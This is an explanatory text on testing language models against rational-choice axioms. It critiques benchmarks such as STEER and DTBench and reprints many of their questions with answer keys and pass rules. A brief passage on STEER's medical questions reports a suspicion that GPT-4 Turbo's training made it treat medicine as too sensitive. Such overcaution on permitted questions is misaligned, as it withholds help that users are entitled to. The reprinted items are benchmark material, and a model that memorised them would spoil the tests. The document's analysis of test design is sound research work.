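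Single-peaked preferences remove the clash. Preferences are single-peaked when the options can be placed on one line, the same for everyone, so that each voter likes options less as they move away from their favourite in either direction. With three options, no voter then ranks the middle one last, because it is either their favourite or lies between their favourite and another option. In the pie example, every division is somebody's last choice, so none of them can be the middle option and the preferences are not single-peaked. With an odd number of single-peaked voters, the middle voter's favourite beats every other option in a majority vote.

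However, the non-dictatorship condition can be misleading when the preference profiles are restricted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a three-person committee in which one member, Zelig, always copies the preferences of whoever is sitting nearest. Zelig is therefore always in the majority, which makes him a dictator by Arrow's definition even though he controls nothing. The condition picks out someone who overrules the others only when people's preferences can vary freely.

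### How far a violation counts as an error

The table orders violations from those that are almost always mistakes to those that often aren't. The order in the middle is a matter of judgement, and a committed follower of Savage would rank mixture independence higher.

| Condition | Is breaking it an error? | Best excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity, strict cycle | Almost always | The chooser sticks to plans, or the outcomes differ in a way worth caring about |
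| Pareto condition | Almost always, if only preferences matter | Personal rights |
| Non-dictatorship | Yes, if preferences can vary freely | The "dictator" only follows the majority |
| Menu independence | Yes, if the options are fully described | The menu carries information or changes what a choice means |
| Transitivity, through indifference | Usually | Differences too small to notice |
| Group ranking always complete and transitive | Depends on whether the group needs a full ranking | Groups need not be rational in the way individuals are |
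| Mixture independence | Disputed | Concern for how a gamble spreads its prizes |
| Continuity | Disputed, and hard to observe | One outcome is infinitely worse than another |
| Completeness | Not by itself | The options are on a par or can't be compared |
| Unrestricted domain | Not if the excluded profiles can't arise | Preferences are known to be single-peaked |
| Arrow's independence | No | The rule uses evidence of how strongly people feel |

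## Deciding what kind of answer each question has

For every question in a test, the tester has to decide whether any answer to it is wrong. Knowing which axioms are disputed helps, but a small change of wording can turn a question with no correct answer into one that has one. Questions fall into three kinds:

- A *prescriptive question* has one answer that every serious theory of rational choice accepts, given what the question states.
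- A *conditional question* has an answer that is correct relative to a theory, rule or goal named in the question.
- A *contested question* is one on which competent theorists defend different answers.

A majority of the three housemates from the previous section prefer curry to pizza, but pizza gets more Borda points. "Should they cook curry or pizza?" is contested, because the answer depends on which voting rule is better. "Which of the two dishes gets more points under the Borda count?" is conditional, and the answer is pizza. If all three housemates preferred pizza and nothing else was at stake, the first question would be prescriptive.

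Testers should do this sorting before they score anything. Otherwise they may be tempted to treat whatever most models answered as correct.

### How STEER found questions with right answers

*STEER* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark, or standard set of test questions, for the economic rationality of language models. It covers 64 "elements of rationality" drawn from the literature on rational choice, limited to abilities that a tester can check against a correct answer. The elements range from adding two numbers to choosing the best auction format for bidders who dislike risk. They include basic skills, decisions by one agent, decisions among several agents, and decisions on behalf of other people.

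Some elements have a clear answer as they stand. In one example, a company has spent $500,000 on a project that needs another $800,000 to finish and will then bring in $700,000. The $500,000 is gone either way, and finishing the project would lose a further $100,000, so the company should abandon it if only money matters.

Other situations have no single right choice, and for these Raman and colleagues often named the concept the answer should satisfy. In one example, two drivers are heading towards each other and must each go left or right. Each gets 20 if they make the same choice and loses 20 if they don't. "Which way should you go?" has no correct answer for a driver who knows nothing about the other's plans. But a tester can ask which pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither driver could do better by changing only their own choice. Both going left is one, and so is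 both going right.

Researchers also looked for special cases in which the answer is clear even though the general problem is hard. Working out the best move in a game usually requires guessing what the opponent will do, but a player can reject a dominated option without guessing, because it is worse than some other option whatever the opponent does. In one STEER game, action X pays the player 93.08 or 74.93, depending on the opponent's move, and action Y pays 0.34 or −75.94, so the player should never choose Y.

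The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms don't settle some of the questions, mostly those about how much risk to take. For these, Raman and colleagues assumed that utility is proportional to money, which makes the risk-neutral answer the "correct" one. They acknowledged that this was a convention. They chose it because it was an easily understood reference point, and did not believe it was right in every circumstance.

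The finished benchmark covered 49 of the 64 elements. Raman and colleagues wrote templates by hand and had GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's best model at the time, turn them into 24,500 multiple-choice questions. Two people checked a tenth of the questions and found 98.5 per cent of that sample valid.

Such a check can confirm that a generated question matches its template, but the template itself may be wrong. STEER's illustration of ambiguity aversion, which uses Ellsberg's urn of 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones, reverses one of the preferences in Ellsberg's paradox. It says that people contradict themselves if they would rather bet on red than on black and would also rather bet on "not black" than on "not red". Someone who thinks there are fewer than 30 black balls can consistently hold both preferences. The paradox arises when people prefer to bet on red over black, but on "not red" over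 "not black".

Raman and colleagues tested 14 models, but their results are now out of date. GPT-4 Turbo did best, answering 64 per cent of questions correctly, and models with fewer than 40 billion parameters could not reliably beat random guessing. GPT-4 Turbo handled the easier questions well, but from level 9 on a difficulty scale that went up to 13, it did no better than guessing. Some questions at level 9 required the model to choose the best reply to an opponent whose move it already knew.

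### How an unstated goal changes the question

In one question, STEER offers a choice between a guaranteed return of $10,000 and a 50 per cent chance of $25,000, and asks, "Which investment should you choose?" The question appears under the heading "Avoidance of Risk-Averse Behavior". The gamble returns $12,500 on average, so a risk-neutral investor takes it, but a risk-averse investor can take the certain $10,000 without breaking any of the four axioms.

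The question has a correct answer only if it states a goal, such as getting the highest average return. Changing the amounts can also give it a correct answer:

| Question | Kind | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Should you take $10,000 for certain or a 50% chance of $25,000? | Contested | None |
| Which of those two has the higher average return? | Conditional | The gamble |
| Should you take $10,000 for certain or a 50% chance of $8,000? | Prescriptive, if more money is better | The certain $10,000 |

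Even a description of how the investor values money may not be enough to settle the answer, because it can also depend on their savings, which STEER's question doesn't mention. Suppose their utility is the logarithm of their total wealth. If they have $10,000 in savings, they take the certain return, because it would bring them to $20,000 and the gamble is worth only as much to them as having about $18,700. If they have $50,000, they take the gamble, because it is worth as much to them as having about $61,200 and the certain return would bring them to only $60,000. Their choice switches at savings of exactly $20,000.

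Other STEER questions do state the goal. One asks which job to choose "to maximize your expected salary", one paying $82,500 or one paying $75,000 with a 50 per cent chance of a $20,000 bonus. The second is correct, because its expected salary is $85,000. One of the medical questions is less explicit. It describes two drugs that might save some patients and harm others, and asks what to do "based solely on this information". Among expected utility questions, GPT-4 Turbo did worst on those about choosing between medical treatments. Raman and colleagues suspected that its training had made it treat medicine as a sensitive subject. Unstated goals could be another reason.

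A question can also give utilities instead of money. In one example, a doctor chooses between two treatments. Treatment A has an 80 per cent chance of an outcome with utility 56 and otherwise has utility 0. Treatment B has a 30 per cent chance of an outcome with utility 124 and otherwise has utility −18. The expected utilities are 44.8 and 24.6, so expected utility theory recommends A. The question looks prescriptive, but it is conditional. Buchak's theory, described in the previous section, allows people to give extra weight to small chances of a good outcome. If they replace the probability of the better outcome with its square root, treatment A is worth about 50 and treatment B about 60, so they choose B.

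STEER's test of the "reflection effect" also depends on a convention. It offers a choice between a certain gain of $50 and a 50 per cent chance of gaining $100, then a choice between a certain loss of $50 and a 50 per cent chance of losing $100. Many people take the certain gain but gamble on the loss. STEER treats this switch as a bias, but it breaks no axiom. Someone might assign a utility of 0 to no change, 0.6 to gaining $50, 1 to gaining $100, −0.6 to losing $50 and −1 to losing $100. The expected utility is then 0.6 for the certain gain and 0.5 for the risky one, and −0.6 for the certain loss and −0.5 for the risky one, so this person maximises expected utility by taking the certain gain and gambling on the loss.

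Sometimes a question's wording is unclear. One STEER question compares two card games. Game ALPHA costs $5 to enter and has an even chance of winning $10 or losing $5. Game BETA costs $10 and pays $15 with 40 per cent probability and $3 otherwise. If the $5 loss comes on top of the entrance fee, the player loses an average of $2.50 on ALPHA and $2.20 on BETA, so BETA is better. If the $5 loss is the entrance fee, the player breaks even on average on ALPHA, so ALPHA is better. The instruction to maximise expected utility doesn't settle which reading is right.

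### Knowing an axiom, applying it and obeying it

A question with a correct answer may not test whether a model's own choices satisfy an axiom. It may instead test whether the model knows what the axiom says, or whether it can draw a conclusion from preferences that the question supplies.

STEER's example question for the Pareto condition tests knowledge of the definition. All 100 voters in a community prefer proposal M to proposal U, but U is chosen, and the question is whether this satisfies "the Pareto Efficiency axiom". A model can answer correctly by recalling the definition, even if it would violate the axiom when making decisions for the community.

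STEER's example for transitivity tests whether the model can draw a conclusion from preferences it is given. The model has to imagine that it prefers tennis to running and running to swimming, and then choose between tennis and swimming. The correct answer is tennis, but it doesn't show whether the model's own preferences are transitive. To find that out, a tester could ask the model to choose between tennis and running, between running and swimming, and between tennis and swimming, in separate conversations and without supplying any preferences. No single answer would be wrong, but the three together might form a cycle, which would violate transitivity. This test doesn't fit STEER's multiple-choice format, in which exactly one of the listed answers is correct.

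People can define transitivity and still violate it, like the coffee drinker in the previous section, and the same may be true of models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Potemkin Understanding* describes a benchmark that scores a model's definition of a concept separately from its ability to recognise, produce and edit examples. The benchmark covers 32 concepts, including some from game theory and the psychology of bias.

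Mixing up the last two kinds of test can change which answer is correct. One STEER question asks the model to suppose it chose $10 today over $20 tomorrow, then offers it $10 in 15 days or $20 in 16 days. Both payments come 15 days later than before, so someone applying the earlier preference consistently would choose the $10. A model answering for itself has good reason to wait one more day for twice as much. STEER's definition of the element supports either answer, because it requires consistency over time but also not taking an early reward when waiting would bring greater utility.

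STEER's labels can mislead as well. It has two elements called "independence", and both test menu independence. In one example, the model chooses between phone A (quality 90, $1,000) and phone B (quality 100, $1,250). The shop assistant then mentions phone C (quality 80, $1,100), and the model chooses again. Phone C is worse than phone A and costs more, so adding it shouldn't change the choice. A model that switches from B to A violates menu independence. The other example does the same with holidays that depend on the weather. Neither example mixes the options with a third lottery, as a test of mixture independence would.

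STEER does include a test of mixture independence, but classes it under cognitive biases, as "Avoidance of the Certainty Effect". The model first chooses between $30 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of $45. It then chooses between a 25 per cent chance of $30 and a 20 per cent chance of $45. Each option in the second pair is equivalent to a 25 per cent chance of receiving the corresponding option in the first pair, and otherwise nothing. Choosing the certain $30 and then the 20 per cent chance of $45 therefore violates mixture independence.

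GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.08 on this element, where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, and 0.51 when Raman and colleagues asked it to explain its reasoning. So the model became more consistent with expected utility theory. Whether it also became more rational depends on how the dispute about Allais's choices, which follow the same pattern, is resolved.

### Theoretical and practical rationality

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, drew a similar distinction between theoretical rationality (having reasonable beliefs) and practical rationality (making good decisions). They gave models questionnaires, puzzles and games from psychology, economics and other fields, and compared the results with published figures for people.

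The stronger models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek v2.5, did better than people at scientific reasoning and on scales of critical thinking. But they tended to overestimate their control over events and to judge arguments by whether the conclusion was believable. Zhou and colleagues concluded that these models excelled at theoretical rationality but had trouble applying it in practice. Most models also scored below people in games that require anticipating other players. The one exception was Google's text-bison, which scored 0.78 overall against 0.72 for people.

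This is weak evidence that models know more about rationality than they put into practice. People did better than the models at inductive, deductive and causal reasoning, all of which Zhou and colleagues classed as theoretical. Some of the practical tests are also about beliefs. In one, the model reads about a study of 995 nurses and 5 doctors, along with a short description of a participant called John, and judges whether he is more likely to be a nurse or a doctor. In other tests, the model rates how far it agrees with self-descriptions such as "I frequently examine my feelings", which doesn't show what it knows about rational choice or how it chooses.

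The scoring of risk is harder to defend. Zhou and colleagues counted a lower willingness to take risks as more rational, whereas STEER counts turning down the risky investment as a failure. A cautious model would therefore gain marks on the first benchmark and lose them on STEER. *Rationality Check!* also rewards caution in some places and penalises it in others. One of its questions offers a choice between nothing and a gamble with a 50 per cent chance of winning $80 and a 50 per cent chance of losing $50. The gamble gains $15 on average, and refusing it counts as loss aversion, which lowers the rationality score even though expected utility theory permits either answer.

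### When dominance is disputed

A prescriptive question can be based on rejecting dominated options only if the possibilities don't depend on the choice. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who wonders whether to study for an exam. The student lists two possibilities, passing and failing, and notices that not studying is more fun in both cases, so not studying appears to dominate studying. But the dominance argument fails because studying affects whether the student passes.

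Theorists disagree about what "depend" means here, as Newcomb's problem shows. A player can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A highly accurate predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted the player would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

Causal decision theory considers only what a choice causes. The money is already in the box or it isn't, so taking both boxes brings $1,000 more either way. Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence about the prediction. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, people who take one box can expect $990,000, and people who take both, $11,000. Even if the predictor is right only 51 per cent of the time, the figures are $510,000 and $491,000.

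*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) points out that many theorists have strong opinions about which theory is best for Newcomb's problem without saying how they measure performance. Choosing a measure can turn the contested question into a conditional one. If a tester asks whether one-boxers or two-boxers leave with more money on average, both camps will say one-boxers, though they will still disagree about what a player standing in front of the boxes should do.

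The same dispute arises when a model plays against a copy of itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If the players choose independently and care only about their own payoffs, defection is the standard answer. A model playing an exact copy that reads the same prompt can expect the copy to match its choice. Evidential decision theory then recommends cooperation, while causal decision theory still recommends defection.

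Zhou and colleagues had copies of the same model play the one-shot prisoner's dilemma against each other and counted defection as rational. A model that identified its opponent as a copy would have had a respectable reason to cooperate, but cooperating would have lowered its score.

### Keeping abilities apart from attitudes

In 2024, the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems, in which a choice is evidence about the behaviour of predictors or similar agents. The dataset, now called DTBench, has 537 handwritten multiple-choice questions, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. There are 407 capability questions, which have correct answers, and 130 are about attitudes, such as whether the model recommends taking one box. Only the capability questions count towards a model's accuracy.

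*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) includes a capability question about Alice, who is about to face a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The question is whether she should buy and wear a sleep mask. To answer it, a model has to work out how seeing the money might affect Alice's choice and therefore the prediction. The paper also includes an attitude question about whether to cooperate or defect in a prisoner's dilemma played by two exact copies. Both questions require an understanding of the situation, but only the first has an answer that the rival theorists should accept.

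Models have nearly mastered the capability questions. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026), Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98 per cent of them right, compared with 40 per cent for random guessing. Their index of how well models reason about conceptual problems includes the capability questions but not the attitude questions.

*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* reports that, in the 2024 paper's results on attitude questions, more capable models were more likely to take one box. It also found that the major models of early 2026 all did so. Capable models might have worked out something that two-boxers have missed, but they might also have picked up the preference from their training, so the pattern doesn't show that one-boxing is correct.

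*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* shows that training can change these attitudes. The researchers trained Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. They graded each answer by the points it would earn on average against the model's other answers to the same prompt. Under this method, an answer that defects can never score below the group's average, so the training favoured defection. Afterwards, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that causal decision theory was correct, although no one had given it a better argument for the theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers switched from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory, and 2 switched the other way.

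It can also be hard to tell which theory an attitude answer supports. Members of the DTBench team discussed this in comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of Anthropic's report on its model Claude Opus 4.7. In one question, an AI assistant notices that a program will train an agent to behave more in line with causal than evidential decision theory, and the model must say whether the assistant has to warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 said no all four times, which the dataset records as the causal answer. But someone who favours evidential decision theory could also think no warning was necessary. The team calls such questions "confounded", and 16 of the questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with evidential decision theory were of this kind.

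Agreement with evidential decision theory is also ambiguous, because functional decision theory gives the same answer to nearly all the questions in DTBench. Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were deciding for every copy of its own reasoning. When the Kimi researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol directly which theory they preferred, both named functional decision theory 100 times out of 100.

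## Building a test for each expected utility axiom

The four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms constrain combinations of preferences, so a single choice between two options can't violate any of them. A test item is therefore a small group of questions with a rule about which combinations of answers pass. The tester asks each question in a separate conversation so that the model can't copy its earlier answers. The tester must also calculate the chance rate, the share of items that random answers would pass.

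Two studies from 2026 built such tests in very different ways. Tak and colleagues gave models written questions and accepted only "A", "B" or "Indifferent" as answers. The models included small open ones such as Qwen3, Olmo 3 and Llama 3.1, some of which could reason in writing before answering.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested twelve models without letting them write out any reasoning. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before producing each token, it scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster described two investment portfolios by their expected return and standard deviation (a measure of how widely returns vary), and ended the prompt with "I choose Option". The scores for "A" and "B" as the next token showed which portfolio the model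 favoured and how strongly. Seven of the models were open, so the researchers could read these scores directly. For the other five, which included Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GPT-4o, they mostly estimated the probabilities by asking each question 20 to 50 times.

The two studies use the same names for four axioms but measure different things under those names. In this table, "random answers" means choosing between A and B by coin toss.

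| Axiom | Tak and colleagues | Random answers pass | Buchanan and Foster | Random answers score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model picks the same option when the order changes | 50% | Share of probability on the labels offered | 100% |
| Transitivity | Three comparisons contain no cycle | 75% | When two comparisons form a chain, the third agrees | 50% |
| Continuity | The model switches once in a 21-step sweep | About 1 in 100,000 | Eight steps include a preference in each direction | 99% |
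| Independence | The preference survives mixing with a third lottery | 50% | The odds between two options survive adding a third | 100% |

A score of 75 per cent is no better than guessing on Tak and colleagues' transitivity test, but random answers would almost never pass even one of their continuity sweeps. Percentages for different axioms are therefore not comparable, even within one study.

### Completeness

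One of Tak and colleagues' completeness items is a choice between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. They asked it twice, swapping the positions of the options, and the model passed if it chose the same option both times. A model that picks at random passes half the time. If it can also answer "Indifferent", and doing so twice counts as a pass, it passes one time in three. A model that always answers "A" does worse than random because it chooses a different option each time and never passes.

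This test measures whether a preference survives a change in the order of the options. A model can fail because it has a gap in its preferences, because it is nearly indifferent, or because it habitually picks the first option. Tak and colleagues found a similar habit in a separate experiment. One version of Olmo 3 seemed to have no preference between a gamble with known odds and one with unknown odds, but its answers mostly depended on the order of the options.

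The result also depends heavily on which items the tester includes. Buchanan and Foster counted how often their seven open models picked the same position after the two portfolios swapped places. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, this never happened in 1,260 pairs. It happened in 14 per cent of pairs when the higher return came with a higher risk, and in 42 per cent when the two portfolios were about equally attractive. Nearly every model will therefore score high on a completeness test full of easy choices.

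"Indifferent" is hard to interpret too. In one example, Qwen3 had to say whether it preferred $20 or $30. It wrote in its reasoning that an AI has no personal preferences and can't receive money, so it should respond with "Indifferent", but it then answered $30.

Buchanan and Foster's completeness score is the total probability that a model gives to the answer labels, A and B. Most models scored above 0.95, but Llama 3.1 70B scored only 0.758. The missing probability went to other tokens, and Buchanan and Foster mention that some models put formatting marks such as asterisks before the letter, so the low score doesn't mean that Llama found a quarter of the portfolios impossible to compare. A model that always chose between A and B at random would still get the maximum score of 1.

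Neither test can distinguish a gap in preferences from indifference. The small-bonus method from the section on disputed axioms can, and it needs three questions:

1. A laptop or a week's holiday?
2. The laptop with $50, or the holiday?
3. The laptop with $50, or the laptop alone?

Suppose the model answers "Indifferent" to the first two questions and takes the $50 in the third. This pattern points to a gap in the model's preferences rather than indifference, and random choices among the three answers would produce it about once in 27 tries. A $50 bonus may be too small to notice next to a holiday, so the tester should repeat the questions with larger bonuses and record where the pattern stops. A gap is not an error by itself, so the result should be treated as a description of the model's preferences and shouldn't lower its score.

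### Transitivity

For transitivity, Tak and colleagues took three options and asked about every pair. If the model has to choose one option from each pair, there are eight possible combinations of answers. Two of them are cycles, so random answers pass 75 per cent of the time.

Allowing "Indifferent" raises the number of combinations to 27. Only 13 of these match a ranking of the three options, so random answers pass 48 per cent of the time if every other combination fails. If only the two strict cycles fail, random answers pass 93 per cent of the time, so testers should report which rule they used.

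Some triples can hardly fail. One of Tak and colleagues' examples has these options:

- Tell a lie that saves a person's life.
- Tell the truth, which results in a person's death.
- Remain silent, which results in a person's death.

Almost any model will prefer the lie to both truth and silence, so any answer it gives about truth and silence will avoid a cycle. The sample prompts also put the lie first in both of its comparisons and silence before truth. A model that always answers "A", regardless of what the options are, therefore passes by ranking the lie first, silence second and truth last.

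A better triple uses options that are close in value but differ in kind:

- a 50 per cent chance of $40
- a 40 per cent chance of $50
- a 25 per cent chance of $80

All three lotteries pay $20 on average, so comparing averages doesn't settle any of the pairs. The tester can also arrange the questions in a circle, so that each lottery comes first once and second once. A model that always picks the first option then produces a cycle and fails. A stricter test asks every question in both orders and requires the model to be both transitive and unaffected by order. Coin tosses would pass this test only about 9 per cent of the time, because 6 of the 64 possible combinations of answers meet both requirements. A risk-neutral model has no strict preference among these lotteries, so the tester should allow it to answer that it is indifferent. Otherwise, it may produce cycles by breaking ties at random.

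Buchanan and Foster also compared three options in pairs, but they scored a triple only if its first two comparisons formed a chain, such as a over b and b over c. The third comparison then either confirms the chain or creates a cycle, so a model choosing at random would score 50 per cent on average. Triples without a chain can't contain a cycle, so leaving them out lowers the score of any model that produces cycles. If 100 of a model's 200 triples start with a chain and 5 of those end in a cycle, the model scores 95 per cent by this method and 97.5 per cent by Tak and colleagues'.

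Four of the twelve models scored a perfect 1 on transitivity, and the lowest score was 0.857, from Claude 4.5 Haiku. But Buchanan and Foster removed the effect of position before scoring. Suppose a model scores "A" 1 point above "B" when portfolio X is first, and 3 points above when portfolio Y is first. The model tends to pick whichever portfolio comes first. The correction takes half the difference between the two leads, which gives a 1-point preference for Y. This is a reasonable way to separate a preference from a position bias. However, a user who asks the question once gets the biased answer, and a series of such answers could contain cycles that the corrected scores don't.

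### Continuity

To test continuity, Tak and colleagues offered a choice between $20 for certain and a gamble that paid $30 with probability p and $10 otherwise. They told the model to maximise its monetary gain and raised p from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 5. A consistent model takes the $20 while p is low and switches to the gamble only once.

The 21 questions allow 2,097,152 combinations of A and B. Only 20 of them contain a single switch from the certain amount to the gamble, so random answers would pass about 1 time in 105,000 if a model must get the whole pattern right. Tak and colleagues say only that departures from the pattern lower the score, so a model may get partial credit. If the score were the share of answers that fit the best single switch, random answers would average about 65 per cent.

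The sweep detects an inconsistency, but not a failure of continuity. A model that takes the gamble at 40 per cent and refuses it at 60 per cent prefers a worse gamble to the $20, and the $20 to a better gamble. No utility function allows that if the model prefers more money. Someone who does violate continuity, by refusing any risk of ending up with $10, would take the $20 at every step up to 95 per cent and the $30 at 100 per cent, so they would switch exactly once and pass.

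Smaller steps don't solve the problem, because a chooser who respects the axiom could still switch between the last uncertain step and certainty. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that continuity conditions have no content for a finite collection of options. A tester should therefore report the result as a check that the model responds sensibly to better odds.

The instruction to maximise money weakens the sweep further, because the model can answer every question except the one at 50 per cent by arithmetic. Prizes without a price would test the model's own preferences. For example, the tester could offer a choice between a certain weekend trip and a gamble that yields either a month-long holiday or nothing. If the model switches between 30 and 35 per cent, the tester also learns that its utility for the weekend is between 0.30 and 0.35, on a scale where nothing is 0 and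 the month is 1.

Buchanan and Foster varied the portfolios rather than the odds. They took three portfolios that the model ranked a, b, c from best to worst, and moved from c to a in eight steps by gradually changing the return and the risk. At each step, the model compared the new portfolio with b. It passed if it preferred b at least once and the new portfolio at least once, in any order. Choosing by coin toss would pass 254 times out of 256, because it fails only if all eight tosses come out the same way. All twelve models scored 1.000, but we learn almost nothing from this, because a model that switched back and forth at every step would have scored the same.

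### Mixture independence

Tak and colleagues tested mixture independence by asking the model which of two lotteries it preferred, mixing both with the same third lottery, and asking again. In their example, $30 and $20 are each mixed with a certain $10, so Option A is a 67 per cent chance of $30, Option B is a 67 per cent chance of $20, and both pay $10 otherwise. They again prompted the model to maximise its monetary gain.

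Anyone who likes money prefers $30 to $20, and a 67 per cent chance of $30 to the same chance of $20. That includes people who make Allais's choices and cautious choosers who follow Buchak's theory, so the item can't separate those who accept mixture independence from those who reject it. A model that fails the item has probably misread the question.

A stronger item uses what economists call a common-ratio pair. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) describes it as a typical test of expected utility theory when each chooser gives one fixed answer. STEER, the benchmark from the previous section, includes this version:

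1. $30 for certain, or an 80 per cent chance of $45?
2. A 25 per cent chance of $30, or a 20 per cent chance of $45?

The second question divides both chances of winning by four, so if the utility of nothing is 0, both answers depend on whether the utility of $30 is more than 0.8 times the utility of $45. A model violates the axiom if it chooses the certain $30 and then the 20 per cent chance of $45, or the 80 per cent chance of $45 and then the 25 per cent chance of $30. The other two combinations pass, so a model that answers at random passes 50 per cent of the time. This rate falls to 12.5 per cent if the tester asks both questions in both orders and requires the model to be consistent throughout.

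The tester shouldn't state a goal here, because "maximise your average winnings" would determine both answers. But many recent models behave as if they had been given that goal anyway. According to *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 nano took a gamble at least 94 per cent of the time when its average payoff was higher than the certain amount, and at most 10 per cent of the time when it was lower. The $45 gamble has the higher average in both questions, at $36 against $30 and $9 against $7.50. A model that compares averages will therefore pass, and the test won't show how it would choose if it couldn't rely on them.

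When the averages were equal, most models in the same study preferred the certain amount. Questions where the averages are close are therefore more informative, and the tester can find them by varying the smaller prize, S. In the first series, the model chooses between S for certain and an 80 per cent chance of $45. In the second, it chooses between a 25 per cent chance of S and a 20 per cent chance of $45. Each series has ten questions, with S rising from $27 to $45 in steps of $2. Under expected utility theory, the choice in both series depends on whether the utility of S is more than 0.8 times the utility of $45, so the model must switch to S at the same amount in each. Random answers would meet this condition about once in 95,000 tries.

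The table gives the results for three choosers who all value each extra dollar equally but treat probabilities differently.

| How the chooser treats probabilities | First series: takes S from | Second series: takes S from |
|---|---|---|
| As stated | $37 | $37 |
| Squares them | $29 | $29 |
| Treats 80%, 25% and 20% as 0.61, 0.29 and 0.26 | $29 | $41 |

The third chooser fails the test, which is the right result. The second chooser, the cautious person from the discussion of Buchak's theory, makes Allais's choices and so violates mixture independence, but passes this test. Dividing both chances by four divides both squares by sixteen, so the comparison between the options stays the same. A thorough test therefore also needs Allais's own lotteries, in which both options include the same chance of $1 million and the tester replaces that $1 million with nothing.

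If a model fails, the cause might be the way the question describes the lottery. To check, the tester can present the second question of the original pair in two stages. The model first picks either $30 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of $45, then has a 75 per cent chance of getting nothing and a 25 per cent chance of receiving what it picked. These are the same two lotteries as before, so a model that picks the $30 here but the $45 in the one-stage version is reacting to the description, and may not be rejecting mixture independence.

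### Menu independence and the remaining indices

The "independence" in Buchanan and Foster's results is menu independence; they didn't test mixture independence. They added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than either of the first two. A simple pass rule would require the model to pick the same portfolio before and after the addition. A model answering at random would pass one time in three.

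Their own rule is stricter, because it requires the odds between the first two portfolios to stay the same when the third is added. If the odds change by a factor of k, the score is 2/(1+k). Suppose a model favours one portfolio by 9 to 1, and by 3 to 1 after the third is added. The odds change by a factor of 3, so the score is 0.5. But the model still favours the same portfolio, so it would pass the simple rule if it always gave its most probable answer.

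Menu independence scores ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B down to 0.301 for GPT-4o and 0.122 for Gemma 4. A model whose token scores are all small has an advantage, since its odds stay close to even and can change less. Buchanan and Foster trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have the same attitude to risk but to choose more or less decisively. The least decisive copy had a menu independence score of 0.948, while a copy with token scores about four times as far apart had a score of 0.496. Spreading the token scores by that factor would on its own lower the menu independence score only to about 0.80, so the larger gaps must also have made the model more sensitive to the third portfolio.

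The study has two more indices. The first, reflexivity, comes from menus in which A and B are the same portfolio. A model scores 1 if it gives both labels equal probability and close to 0 if it nearly always picks the same label. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemma 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite all scored 0.000. Reflexivity was lower than menu independence for eleven of the twelve models, although Buchanan and Foster call menu independence the weakest axiom in their results. They point out that always picking the same label does no harm when the portfolios are identical. The score is useful mainly as a measure of label bias, and it is sensitive to wording. Ministral 3's score rose from 0.088 to 0.725 when the researchers presented the same portfolios in a more compact format.

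The other index, monotonicity, is the share of menus in which the model favours a portfolio that has both a higher return and a lower risk. All twelve models scored 1.000, where random choice would score 0.5. This is better evidence than their perfect continuity scores, though Buchanan and Foster acknowledge that rationality alone doesn't require monotonicity. Someone who enjoys risk could prefer the riskier portfolio and still maximise expected utility. Using a separate set of menus, however, the researchers estimated that all twelve models were averse to risk.

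Training can also improve the models' scores. After training, the least decisive copy of Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.994 on reflexivity, up from 0.836, and 1.000 on transitivity. But the training directly penalised label bias, cycles, and changes in the odds when a third option appeared. It was therefore meant to produce high scores on the same kinds of menus, and those scores don't show that the model would be as consistent about anything other than portfolios.

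### The effect of reasoning

Tak and colleagues found that reasoning raises axiom scores. Their comparison was fairly direct, because they could switch reasoning on and off in Qwen3 and compare the reasoning version of Olmo 3 with its conversational version. They also tried to give the models emotions, either by asking them to act angry, joyful, sad or afraid, or by altering the models' internal activity as they answered. Both methods lowered the scores modestly, and stronger versions lowered them more.

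Part of the gain from reasoning could be better arithmetic. The continuity and independence items included an instruction to maximise money, so a model that calculates correctly passes them whatever its own preferences are. The completeness and transitivity items didn't always include a goal, so improvements on them are better evidence that reasoning makes preferences more stable.

Buchanan and Foster's results at first seem to show the opposite. When they asked four open models to explain their reasoning before choosing, bias towards one position grew in all four, and in Qwen3 8B it changed direction. They estimate that Llama 3.1 8B favoured the first of two equally good portfolios by about 1.2 to 1 without an explanation and by about 14 to 1 with one.

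The difference may lie in how the models learned to reason. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models choices between pairs of gambles and asked each question ten times. The reasoning models, which included GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave nearly the same answers whichever gamble came first, but the order strongly affected conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Ge and colleagues compared different versions of the same open models, training in mathematical reasoning seemed to separate the two groups. Asking a model for an explanation doesn't supply that training, which may explain why it failed to remove the bias in Buchanan and Foster's models.

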